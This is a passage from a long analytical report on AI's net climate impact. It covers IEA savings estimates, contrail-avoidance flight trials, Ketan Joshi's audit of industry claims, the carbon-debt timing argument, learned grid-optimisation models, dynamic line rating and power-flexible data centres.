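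The evidence is weakest for light industry, which provides the largest saving in the table. The IEA cites factories run by Siemens in Erlangen, Nvidia in Guadalajara and Schneider Electric in Wuxi, where energy use per unit of output fell by 25–42%. All three companies sell the kind of technology they were showcasing. They also introduced robots and digital twins (detailed computer models of a factory) at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI control of energy use. Energy use per unit can also fall simply because a factory is busier, since lighting and ventilation use about the same energy whether the factory runs at half or full capacity.

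The agency did not apply these percentages to the whole sector, and its average of 8% is far lower. It sensibly expects larger savings from light industry than from steel, because energy is a small part of the cost of making electronics or furniture and managers have paid less attention to waste. But this also makes them less likely to buy the software, since a furniture maker may hardly notice an 8% saving on energy, whereas a 3% saving gives a steelmaker an advantage over its competitors.

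### Vehicles and contrails

In transport, too, most of the IEA's examples come from companies. Carnival, the cruise operator, reported a 5% fuel saving across its fleet, and Walmart reported 5–7% from using AI to predict when its vehicles need maintenance. Greenplan, a start-up that DHL Express funded, claims that its route planner saves up to 20% of fuel costs. That figure is a best case, and it depends heavily on the baseline, because delivery companies were already using conventional route-planning software.

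Light industry and transport together account for about 70% of the 13.5 EJ. The sectors with better measurements, heavy industry and buildings, account for only about 4 EJ.

Airlines have run the most careful trials of AI in transport, but these concern contrails rather than fuel. Contrails are thin ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air and trap heat. *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026), an Associated Press article, cites an estimate by the research group Contrails.org that they cause 1–2% of global warming. In 2019, 3% of flights caused 80% of the warming from contrails, so airlines could prevent much of it by changing the altitude of a small share of flights. Google's AI uses weather and satellite data to predict where contrails will form.

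In Google's first test with American Airlines, which the companies reported in 2023, pilots flew 70 flights over six months. The Business Travel Magazine reports that contrail length, measured in satellite images, was 54% lower on flights where pilots used the predictions than on the other flights. The flights that avoided contrails burned about 2% more fuel.

The partners then ran a much larger randomised trial, covering 2,400 transatlantic flights between January and May 2025, according to R&D World. For half of the flights, the airline's dispatchers, who plan the routes, could choose a plan designed to avoid contrails. The other half served as the control group. Only 112 flights flew the avoidance plan. On those, contrail formation fell by 62%, and Google estimated that their warming effect fell by 69%.

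*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) reports a reduction of 11.6% across all 1,232 flights that were eligible for the plan. This lower figure is the better guide to what happens when an airline gives its dispatchers the tool. Eligibility was random, but dispatchers chose the 112 flights, which may have differed from the rest. If every flight had been equally likely to form contrails, a 62% cut on 112 flights would have lowered the total by only about 6%. The actual reduction was larger, perhaps because dispatchers picked flights with more contrails to avoid, or perhaps by luck.

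Dispatchers took part voluntarily and could decline for any reason. Some software features were also unavailable for the contrail flights, which made it harder to plan around the busy Atlantic tracks that controllers redraw daily to suit the winds. The research team calls the low take-up a "primary bottleneck" to using the method across a whole airline. The measurements are also limited, because an earlier comparison found that the type of satellite used in the trial detects only 42% of the contrail length visible in sharper images.

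Other airlines and governments are now testing the idea. More than 80 Cathay Pacific flights followed avoidance routes, according to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*. Galen (2026) reports in *Cathay Pacific and Google Test AI Contrail Avoidance* that the warming effect of their contrails fell by roughly 40%, and that the partners are expanding the trial. In the UK, a 30-month programme called Operation Blue Skies will test whether air traffic controllers can steer flights away from areas where contrails form, which dispatchers often chose not to do. On 20–40 days in each of the next two winters, controllers will tell some flights over the north-eastern Atlantic to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet. About 10,000 flights will pass through the area on those days, and McDermott reports that hundreds of them will change altitude. The programme costs £5 million, and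 the Department for Transport is paying £2.65 million of it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026).

Contrail avoidance works for as long as airlines keep doing it, and so far they have done it only in trials. If it became routine, its climate benefit would be in addition to the 1.4 Gt, which counts only CO2, but flights would use a little more fuel.

### Why energy companies are slow to adopt AI

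The contrail trial is unusual because it measured both how well a tool works and how often it is used. About 9% of the eligible flights followed the contrail-avoidance plan. For road freight, the IEA assumes that 50–70% of the sector will adopt AI by 2035, depending on the country. Truck operators have a stronger motive because they save fuel, whereas airlines avoiding contrails do not, but the contrast shows that a tool can do well in a trial and still be far from normal practice.

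In a 2025 IEA survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier to using AI. Limited knowledge of what AI could do for them and concerns about data protection came next. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI specialists among staff in utilities, oil, gas and mining was on average 40% lower than in fields such as finance and technology. Spencer and Singh add that hiring outside AI firms is only a partial solution, because these firms often know little about energy markets and regulation.

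Spencer and Singh treat fragmented data as a major obstacle for electricity companies, though it was not among the survey's answers. Records of demand, breakdowns and the condition of equipment are kept in separate old systems, often in incompatible formats. Cybersecurity rules restrict what data grid operators can share and whether they can connect an AI model to their live controls. The rules guard against attackers, who could cause a blackout if they gained control of the software.

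Much equipment can't supply data. Smart meters make up an estimated 43% of the world's electricity meters and only 10–15% of its gas meters. Utilities can also have a financial reason not to use software. In many countries, regulators allow them to earn a fixed return on what they invest in physical assets, so a utility can profit more from a new power line than from cheaper software that makes the line unnecessary.

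Some of these barriers may fall faster than the survey suggests. General-purpose AI can now write much of the code that connects a model to a factory's systems, and Spencer and Singh report that energy companies increasingly use language models to work with their data. This should ease the skills shortage, but it will do less for a factory without sensors or a utility whose profits depend on construction.

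In 2025 the IEA wrote that there was "currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these AI tools, and that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. A year later, Spencer and Singh found that uptake was growing but that most successes were still individual projects.

### What would settle whether 5% is reachable

The most useful new evidence would be better adoption figures. The IEA calculates that existing tools would have to spread to about a third of heavy industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry just to cancel the data centre emissions in its 2025 central projection. In 2025, fewer than 20% of industrial companies had introduced AI tools of any kind, and some of those tools do jobs, such as supply chain management, that save little energy. A yearly count of the plants and buildings where AI controls energy use would show whether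 adoption is approaching these levels.

The size of the saving also needs testing, especially in light industry. Researchers could repeat the trial by Luo and colleagues in a few hundred ordinary factories and check three years later whether the AI is still running. Freight companies could run a similar trial by giving the software to a random half of their trucks and comparing fuel use. The results would be more credible if the companies selling the software did not run the trials.

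Errors in the two assumptions multiply. If AI tools save half as much per site as the IEA assumes and reach half as many sites, the saving falls from 1,400 Mt to 350 Mt, which is what the IEA now expects data centres to emit in 2035.

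## The sceptical case that the evidence is weak and emissions are rising

The IEA's 1.4 Gt is what AI might save by 2035, but data centres are already emitting CO2. They used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025 and caused about 189 Mt of CO2 emissions, according to a UN University estimate reported in WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) contrasts technology companies' aim of becoming carbon neutral by 2030 with Google's admission that "reducing emissions may be challenging" as it builds AI into more products.

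Sceptics argue that companies have not backed up their claims about AI's climate benefits. They add that the tools that cut emissions are not the ones using most of the capacity in new data centres. They also argue that later savings cannot undo the damage done by CO2 emitted today.

### The audit of 154 claims

Ketan Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax* (February 2026) is the most detailed check of the claims so far. A consortium of environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth US and Stand.earth, commissioned and published it. Joshi selected eight prominent documents that present AI as a net benefit to the climate: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the article by Stern and his colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report and four Microsoft publications.

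In September and October 2025, Joshi went through the documents and listed every claim that some AI technology would cut emissions. For each claim, he noted the type of AI and the strongest evidence the document cited. He has put the raw data online, so anyone can check how he classified the claims.

| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A company's website or report | 29% |
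| A published academic paper | 26% |
| News media, NGOs, other institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |

Some of the references Joshi followed up were weak. The IEA cited a cost-estimating company's website, which offers no primary evidence, for its claim that AI tools could avoid up to 50% of wasted building materials. The agency's source for Carnival's 5% fuel saving was a shipping website that lists no human authors.

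Google reported that its rooftop-mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 Mt of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes that running the tool emitted. According to the footnotes, the 6 Mt includes all the emissions the solar panels avoid, whether or not the tool influenced the decision to install them. The tool may still be worthwhile. Even if it was responsible for only one panel in a hundred, it avoided 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times its own emissions.

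Joshi classed 150 of the claims as "traditional" AI. The other four concerned consumer chatbots and similar products, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which is a claim about productivity, not emissions. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to "a verifiable and substantial level of emissions reductions".

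Microsoft and Google sell these products and would gladly publicise such a case, so its absence from their own reports counts against them. But a chatbot's effect is harder to measure than a cooling system's, because it works through advice, which can't be metered. Researchers have come closest in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate. A conversation with a personalised climate chatbot corrected some of their mistaken ideas about which actions matter and strengthened their intentions to take effective ones. The experiment measured intentions rather than actions, and people often don't do what they intend.

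### What a missing citation shows

The campaign groups drew a stronger conclusion than the audit supports. In the audit, 26% of claims cited academic papers. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) calls the other 74% "unproven" and the industry's claims as a whole "a hoax".

The 74% includes claims that cite company reports, and some of those reports contain real measurements. If a cement maker meters its kiln and publishes a 2% fuel saving on its website, the saving is weakly documented but may be real. Academic publication doesn't guarantee that a figure is reliable either, since several papers repeated BCG's 5–10%.

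The 36% of claims in the audit that have no citation are unproven, because readers cannot check them, but they may still be true. To show that a claim is false, someone would have to measure the effect and find none, or find an error in the calculation. The audit does neither for most of the 154 claims.

A company that had a good trial would normally cite it, so uncited claims are probably weaker on average. The burden of proof also lies with whoever wants credit for a saving, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a gas-powered data centre would be right to count an uncited benefit as zero, even though the true figure may be higher.

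Joshi acknowledges several limits of his analysis. He chose the documents for their prominence and under time pressure. Some of the statements he counted did not mention emissions, only something that might lower them, such as cheaper nuclear power. In 17 cases the type of AI was unclear, and he classed these as traditional because none involved a consumer product. Each claim also counts once, whether it concerns one building or the whole power sector, so the percentages don't measure tonnes of emissions.

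Most importantly, Joshi did not examine the mathematical models behind the gigatonne estimates. He argues that weak case studies cast doubt on the models too, since many of the models draw on the same examples. This is a fair criticism of the IEA's 1.4 Gt, which the agency built up from real projects. It applies less to the estimate by Stern and his colleagues, which depends mainly on assumed ratings for 2035. The audit gives grounds to doubt both estimates, but it doesn't justify Joshi's conclusion that the assertion of a net benefit "lacks any credible basis".

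He also acknowledges that many of the examples cite academic work and include measured reductions. *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine*, a sceptical opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, also accepts that older AI systems have brought "genuine—if modest" efficiency gains. On this point the sceptics' view is closer to the IEA's than the word "hoax" suggests.

Counting references is a crude test, and *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) proposes better ones for efficiency claims about data centres. One is to check whether a claim is about the impact per unit of computing or the total impact. Google reported more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, while its data centres' total electricity use grew by 27% in 2024. Both figures can be accurate, but the effect on the climate depends on the total.

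### How the companies and the IEA responded

Google stood by its published methods, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to the National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. Google has published principles for counting the emissions it helps others avoid. But publishing a method does not establish that its baseline is right, and the rooftop figure shows how much the estimate depends on that choice.

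The IEA had already warned that its 1.4 Gt was only a potential saving, and the figure leaves out rebound effects. The agency was less careful in a video presentation that Joshi quotes, where it said the potential savings would "far outweigh" the direct emissions even with rebound effects included.

Microsoft's scientists had put their case in one of the audited documents, *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, a comment article in *Nature*. In it, Luers, Koomey and colleagues called on researchers to explore scenarios for how AI could help the climate instead of harming it. They were asking for evidence more than claiming to have it, although the article also includes a chart that suggests a net reduction.

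### Whether the useful AI needs the data centre boom

David Rolnick, a co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI, has criticised the sales pitch that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. In a post that Joshi quotes, he wrote that the AI that helps is generally very different from the AI that uses the energy, and that "we can have the former without the latter". If he is right, a company cannot justify a data centre for chatbots by citing the benefits of AI wind forecasting.

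Language models use more energy than traditional AI models, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why. A traditional model usually has fewer than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and runs through them once to give an answer. A language model is far larger and runs through its parameters again for every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. If a wind-forecasting model has 10 million parameters and a language model has 100 billion, a 1,000-token answer takes about ten million times as much computing as one wind forecast.

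Joshi cites scenarios from Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. The capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

However, the audit's figure of 97% for traditional AI overstates how cleanly traditional and generative AI can be separated. Joshi counted "narrow" generative tools as traditional, including programs that generate new chemical structures and chatbots trained only on climate reports, because they run on a much smaller scale than ChatGPT. That reason is sensible, but it means his categories divide AI by scale and purpose rather than by whether it is generative. A laboratory that uses a generative model to propose battery materials is using technology closely related to the software that the campaigners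 object to.

Task-specific and general-purpose AI also share chips, programming tools and researchers, and DeepMind works on both. Revenue from chatbots pays for better chips, which make scientific models cheaper to train. But chatbots also compete with scientists for chips and staff, and Joshi argues that data centres divert finance, batteries and wind turbines from the energy transition. DeepMind was already cutting the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, which supports Rolnick's position because it shows that tools of that kind did not need the boom.

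Joshi's argument is weaker for tools that do not exist yet. The documents he audited date from 2023 to 2025, and general-purpose agents took on much more research during 2026. If an agent writes and trains a wind forecaster, his method would credit the saving to traditional AI, although a general-purpose model built the forecaster. Energy researchers who rely on such agents could not simply give up the large models and keep the benefits.

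Even then, researchers would need only part of the boom. They benefit when millions of other customers help to pay for training a large model, but answering those customers' questions uses additional electricity, most of it for purposes unrelated to the climate. Neither side can yet say how large the useful part is. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* found almost no published measurements of the environmental impact of agents. More research also does not by itself avoid any emissions.

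The conflation argument therefore holds for most of the savings measured so far, in cooling systems, cement plants and flight planning. It does not show whether large general-purpose models will be worth their emissions as research tools, as Schmidt and Amodei are betting they will be.

### Emissions now, savings later

John Sterman, who directs the System Dynamics Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jennifer Turliuk, the president of Koru Labs, make the fullest argument about timing. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter for a forthcoming book, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) say AI creates a "carbon debt" because its emissions are growing today, while the reductions it makes possible will take years to arrive. They write that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality", since the extra warming in the meantime does lasting damage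 even if the reductions eventually offset the emissions.

Most of that time passes after the discovery, as the technology moves from pilot plant to mass deployment. *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh's article on the chapter, reports Sterman's examples of lasting damage as rising seas and burned forests. The sea level does not drop back even if emissions later return to what they would have been without AI.

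An invented example shows how the debt works. An AI research programme emits 10 Mt of CO2 a year from 2027 to 2031. It discovers a cleaner industrial process, which then needs five more years of pilot plants and first commercial plants. From 2037, the process avoids 10 Mt of CO2 a year.

| End of year | Emitted so far (Mt) | Avoided so far (Mt) | Net addition (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 50 | 0 | +50 |
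| 2036 | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| 2041 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2051 | 50 | 150 | −100 |

The programme's total savings offset its total emissions by the end of 2041, after fifteen years in which it made the world slightly warmer. Warming roughly follows cumulative emissions, so one way to compare the harm with the benefit is to take the net CO2 the programme has added by the end of each year and sum those figures. By 2041 the sum is 500 "megatonne-years" of extra CO2, which later savings do not balance until 2051. Some damage, such as a lost ice sheet, would not reverse even then.

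The result depends heavily on the size of the saving. If the new process avoids 100 Mt a year, it offsets the 50 Mt in the first half of 2037 and balances the megatonne-years in 2039. Optimists expect discoveries of this kind. Sceptics reply that only the emissions are certain, and that a 10% chance of avoiding 100 Mt a year avoids the same amount on average as a certain saving of 10 Mt a year.

Timing matters much less for tools that cut emissions straight away. *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (Xu, Akinci and McComb, 2026) sets out formulas for comparing early emissions with later savings. In an illustrative calculation for a university laboratory building, AI controls avoid about 745 tonnes of emissions a year, and running them causes 2.4 tonnes. If setting up the system emitted 100 tonnes, the savings would offset that in about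 seven weeks. The calculation assumes the controls save 8% of electricity and 5% of heat, but the savings could be far smaller and still offset the setup emissions within a year.

Timing can change which tool is better. Xu and colleagues compare AI control of heating and cooling, which saves 7.5 tonnes a year from the start, with AI that predicts equipment faults, which saves 12.5 tonnes a year from the fifth year. Over ten years, after subtracting the AI's own emissions, the fault predictor saves more, 67 tonnes to 65. If each year's delay reduces the value of a saved tonne by about 3%, the heating and cooling control has the higher total, 54.7 to 52.6. The 3% rate is a judgement about how much to value early cuts and can't be measured.

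### How large the debt could be

Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports a separate study's estimate that rapid AI deployment could add almost 3 Gt of CO2 before the savings begin to outweigh AI's own emissions. That is about four weeks of the world's current fossil emissions. It would warm the planet by just over 0.001°C, using the usual rule of thumb of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt. Emissions of this size are worth avoiding, but they would not decide whether the world meets its climate goals.

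Sterman and Turliuk's figure is much larger because it assumes no new climate policy and runs to the end of the century. They added AI to En-ROADS, a climate simulator that MIT Sloan develops with the non-profit Climate Interactive. The direct emissions add roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100, according to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026). By the same rule of thumb, that corresponds to about 220 Gt, or some 3 Gt a year, sixteen times what data centres emit now. The figure also covers all data centres, including those used for banking and web hosting, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*.

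In the simulator, faster economic growth does more harm than AI's computing. If AI eventually raised world output by 25%, warming in 2100 would reach 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C. Ye and colleagues similarly find that AI raises emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies.

Sterman also tested a breakthrough in which ideas from AI halved the cost of new nuclear power stations. The climate benefit was negligible. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced wind and solar plants that would otherwise have been built. Clean inventions can therefore displace other clean technology, especially in electricity, where cheap clean options already exist. A cheap way to make clean steel would mostly compete with coal-fired furnaces, so it would prevent more emissions.

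None of this is a case for stopping AI. Turliuk's earlier thesis, *The Net Climate Impact of AI* (2025), concluded that AI could still bring a net benefit in specific uses, particularly in energy systems. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, the source of the 3 Gt estimate, states that its result is "not an argument against AI" and calls for a faster supply of clean electricity.

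Waiting for cleaner electricity also delays the savings. If the hypothetical research programme started five years later, when electricity is half as dirty, it would emit 25 Mt instead of 50 Mt, but the new process would also arrive five years later, forgoing 50 Mt of savings. If the discovery is certain, the delay raises net emissions by 25 Mt. If the chance of success is below 50%, waiting lowers net emissions on average. Running the programme on clean power from the start would avoid most of its emissions without delaying the savings.

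## Can AI get more clean power out of existing grids?

When the lines out of a windy region are full, the grid operator tells wind farms to reduce their output, which is called curtailment, and a gas or coal plant nearer the customers burns fuel instead. A tool that gets more of this clean power through the lines cuts emissions straight away, so the delay that worries Sterman and Turliuk hardly applies. Stern and his colleagues also rely on better forecasting and grid management for much of their estimate.

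Congestion on full power lines also added $12 billion to US wholesale power costs in 2024, according to a draft government study covered in Howland's *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?* (2026).

Existing grids can carry noticeably more power than they do now, but most of the gains measured on working lines come from sensors and ordinary software. AI's most impressive grid calculations have been on test networks. On real grids, it has done best at adjusting demand.

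### What a grid operator decides

The grid operator decides a day ahead which plants to start, because a large coal plant needs hours to warm up. On the day, it sets how much each plant should produce, and in many markets it does this every five minutes. It has to keep every line within its limit, with enough slack for the grid to survive the sudden loss of any one line or power station.

Take an invented city that needs 1,000 MW. A distant coal plant can supply it for $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) over a line that carries 600 MW, and a gas plant in the city charges $50. The cheapest solution is 600 MW of coal power and 400 MW of gas power. A real grid has thousands of plants and lines, and finding the cheapest safe combination is called the optimal power flow problem. In simplified form, it is:

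minimise Σ cᵢ(gᵢ), subject to

- gᵢ − dᵢ = power flowing out of bus i along its lines
- gᵢ,min ≤ gᵢ ≤ gᵢ,max
- Vᵢ,min ≤ Vᵢ ≤ Vᵢ,max
- Sₗ ≤ Sₗ,max for every line l

A bus is a junction where lines, power plants or customers connect. At bus i, gᵢ is the generation, cᵢ(gᵢ) is the cost of that generation, dᵢ is the demand and Vᵢ is the voltage. Sₗ is the flow on line l. The full problem also has a second balance equation for reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating current and supports the voltage.

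The power flows make the problem hard to solve. The power that bus i sends towards bus k is roughly VᵢVₖ(G cos θ + B sin θ), where θ is the difference in timing between the voltage waves at the two ends (the voltage angle), and G and B describe the line. Because the sine and cosine terms are curves, a solver can't calculate the answer in one go, so it starts with a guess, checks how badly the guess breaks the rules, adjusts it and repeats. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 24 seconds on a synthetic Texas grid with about 2,000 buses at normal demand, and 83 seconds when demand was less than 10% higher. At 83 seconds each, checking a thousand possible breakdowns one after another would take 23 hours. Operators therefore often use a simplified version, called DC, that replaces the curves with straight lines, and check the result afterwards.

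### How a learned model speeds up the calculation

Researchers at Microsoft, two US universities and elsewhere developed GridSFM, a neural network with 15 million parameters. They trained it for about a week on solved problems from 54 power networks, until it could produce generator settings directly from a grid's layout and demand. They then adapted it to individual grids, using 100 solved examples for each.

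The model's answer is close to the best one but may break some limits. An operator can give it to a conventional solver as a first guess (a "warm start"), or use a shorter calculation to find the nearest answer that obeys every limit. On a network of 10,000 buses, the shorter calculation produced answers that typically cost 0.57% more than the solver's best.

*Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) separately tested whether a real grid could follow GridSFM's answers. After extra training on 100 examples from a synthetic Texas grid, the model came within 0.44% of the lowest cost. But in a typical case, supply and demand at the worst bus differed by 89 MW, and in 24% of cases at least one line was overloaded. Without the extra training, the typical worst mismatch was 648 MW, the output of a sizeable power station. On a South Carolina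 network, every version of the model gave answers that overloaded lines in every case.

An operator can't send out such instructions. If generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops and reserve plants have to fill the gap. An overloaded line heats up and sags until protective equipment disconnects it, which pushes its power onto neighbouring lines and can start a large blackout. Every GridSFM answer in the test therefore still needed a conventional solver.

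The table shows how much a warm start sped up the solver. A value of 1 means no gain.

| Test and network | Start from the simplified DC answer | Start from GridSFM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bhan and colleagues, Texas, about 2,000 buses | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Bhan and colleagues, 6,470 buses | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Bhan and colleagues, 10,000 buses | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Kemabonta and colleagues, Texas, 2,000 buses | 1.17 | 1.12 |
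| Kemabonta and colleagues, South Carolina, 500 buses | 1.48 | 1.55 |

The two teams' figures are not directly comparable. Bhan and colleagues counted the solver's steps, while Kemabonta and colleagues measured its running time. Kemabonta and colleagues also took voltages directly from the model, whereas Bhan and colleagues calculated most of them afterwards from the physics. In the second test, the solver needed only about six seconds for Texas without help, and a better starting point could not have helped much. Even starting from the correct answer made the solver only 1.17 times as fast for Texas and 1.49 times as fast for South Carolina. The DC answer, which needs no AI, did about as well as GridSFM.

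Other test results are also mixed. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) found that low cost and good accuracy don't guarantee a usable answer, and that constraint violations grow with the size of the network. A solver-based repair failed in 108 of 1,000 cases on a 300-bus grid. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports speedups of up to a thousandfold, with very small violations, on local distribution networks of up to 8,500 nodes. That method used a power flow solver during training. Training with only a penalty for violations failed on every network.

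All these results come from test networks. The IEA (2025) surveyed grid operators in 13 countries and found that only 23% used AI in real-time operation, compared with 54% for planning grid development. Regulators require operators to explain their decisions after an incident, which is hard when those decisions rely on a neural network. A faster solver cuts emissions only if operators use the time it saves to run the grid closer to its true limits, and nobody has measured how much more clean power this would let the grid deliver.

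### Line ratings that follow the weather

A line's limit is mostly a matter of heat. The current warms the wire, and a hot wire stretches and sags. Operators traditionally use a fixed limit that assumes warm, still weather. Dynamic line rating replaces it with one based on actual conditions, using a heat balance:

maximum current = √((heat lost to the air − heat gained from the sun) ÷ electrical resistance)

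A wire carrying 20% more current has to shed 44% more heat, because heating rises with the square of the current (1.2² = 1.44). A moderate wind can easily provide the extra cooling, and it often blows when wind farms have the most power to sell.

Lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their fixed rating for about 90% of the year, according to the IEA. Sensors also show when the safe limit is below the fixed rating. PPL Electric Utilities in the US avoided $65 million of congestion costs in a year on a single line, while equipping a line typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars. In Norway, the grid company Arva saved €30 million by connecting a wind farm without upgrading a line. These results come from working grids, but they are financial, and cutting congestion costs doesn't necessarily cut CO2 emissions.

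AI's part in this is limited, and the IEA says the technology "does not necessarily rely on AI". Sensors or weather stations supply the measurements, and the formula above is ordinary engineering. AI can help predict tomorrow's limit, so that the operator can plan around it, and can help decide how best to use the extra capacity.

### The IEA's 175 GW

IEA's *Artificial intelligence* web page estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications in the electricity sector could unlock 175 GW of transmission capacity. That figure matches the top of a range in the agency's 2025 report, which estimated that dynamic line rating could release 115–175 GW. The page omits the lower end and attributes to AI a gain that depends mostly on sensors.

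The range is plausible, since its two ends correspond to gains of 20% and 30% on about 580 GW of lines, the same percentages the IEA gives for a typical line. But 175 GW of extra line capacity would not deliver that much extra clean power, because electricity may cross several lines on its way to a city, and extra room on one is useless if the next is full. On most lines the fixed limit rarely matters. The French grid operator RTE estimates that equipping just 20 of its lines would bring the greatest benefit.

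New programmes also combine AI with other equipment. In September 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $1.9 billion to advanced transmission projects that it expects to add 23 GW of capacity, according to Howland's *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (2026). The money will pay for high-tech cables, sensors and controls in 31 projects, as Canary Media's *Advanced grid tech gets a $1.9B DOE boost* reports, so most of any gain could come from hardware. The software vendor OATI projects that combining line ratings, coordination between regions and AI-enhanced dispatch could add up to 20% more capacity without new wires, according to Martucci's *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity* (2026).

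### Network switching and fault detection

Electricity spreads across all available paths, so one line can be full while a neighbouring line has spare capacity. An operator can relieve the full line by opening or closing switches to change the paths. Fifty switches allow about a million billion layouts, and each promising one needs a power flow calculation. A learned model could quickly discard the bad layouts and leave a few for the solver, which is one of the uses Bhan and colleagues have in mind for GridSFM.

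The best figure from real-world operation comes second-hand from a report by the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, which mentions that this kind of optimisation reduced curtailment at a US wind plant by 77%. The report doesn't name the plant or the baseline, or attribute the result to AI. Conventional optimisation software can also search for better layouts, so the figure is better evidence for switching than for AI.

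Fault detection mainly improves reliability. According to the IEA, AI and sensors shorten outages by 30–50% by showing repair crews where to go. In the US, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers. Spencer and Singh report that the tools have significantly reduced outages, but their source is the company that sells them. Faster repairs reduce CO2 emissions when the broken line was carrying wind power, but can raise them when it connected a coal plant.

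### Batteries, cars and buildings

Operators can also fit demand to the available power. Batteries can charge when wind farms would otherwise have to cut their output, and electric cars parked overnight can charge during the windiest hours. A timer and a cheap night tariff can already shift much of this charging. AI becomes more useful when thousands of devices have to respond to changing weather and a congested local network.

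The largest operating example in the IEA's collection covers 250,000 buildings in eight European countries. Software adjusts more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in response to market conditions. Spencer and Singh report that this has made 2 GW of demand flexible, or about 8 kW per building. The 2 GW is the amount the system can shift, so the CO2 saving depends on how often it does so and which power plants reduce their output as a result.

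Flexible equipment can raise emissions. Suppose a battery returns 85% of the electricity it stores, charges from a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, and in the evening replaces gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Each MWh it delivers then causes 1.06 tonnes of CO2 and avoids 0.4, but the owner still makes money if the evening price is high enough.

### Data centres that can turn down

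In one of the most detailed recent trials, the start-up Emerald AI tested its software on 256 AI chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) sorted computing jobs by how much delay users would accept. Live services had to keep running at full speed, while some training jobs could lose up to half their speed over several hours. On two days of high demand, the software slowed or paused flexible jobs and cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours, while keeping every job within its agreed limit.

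A later trial in London was harder, because the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. It controlled 96 newer chips with a total power demand of 130 kilowatts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets over five days. In a simulated emergency, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and in other tests it held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. It also followed a signal, updated every five minutes, of how dirty the grid's electricity was. In a separate US test, the team moved 10% of a cluster's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak.

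These trials are good evidence that the control works, because they used real equipment and demanding targets. But most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and the jobs in Phoenix and London were representative mixes chosen for the tests. A large AI data centre can use more than 100 MW, nearly 800 times as much as the London cluster. Some data centre operators rent out their space and can't see which jobs could wait. Spencer and Singh add that leaving chips idle is expensive because they cost far more than the electricity.

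Occasionally cutting a data centre's power use has a small climate benefit, because most of the computing happens later. Suppose a 100 MW data centre cuts its power use by a quarter for 200 hours a year, which moves 5,000 MWh to other times. If electricity at those times causes 0.2 tonnes less CO2 per MWh, the saving is 1,000 tonnes. Running the centre at full power for a year causes about 350,000 tonnes, assuming 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Following a carbon signal all year would save more but delay more work.

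Flexibility appeals to the industry mainly because it could speed up connection to the grid. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) lists faster connection among the aims of an alliance that Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia have launched. Colangelo and colleagues cite an estimate that cutting data centres' power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year would make room for 100 GW of new data centres in the US. Running at full power all year, these would use 876 TWh, about 1.8 times what the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. Flexibility may avoid the need for some new power plants, but it could also let emissions from data centres grow faster.

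### From extra line capacity to tonnes of CO2

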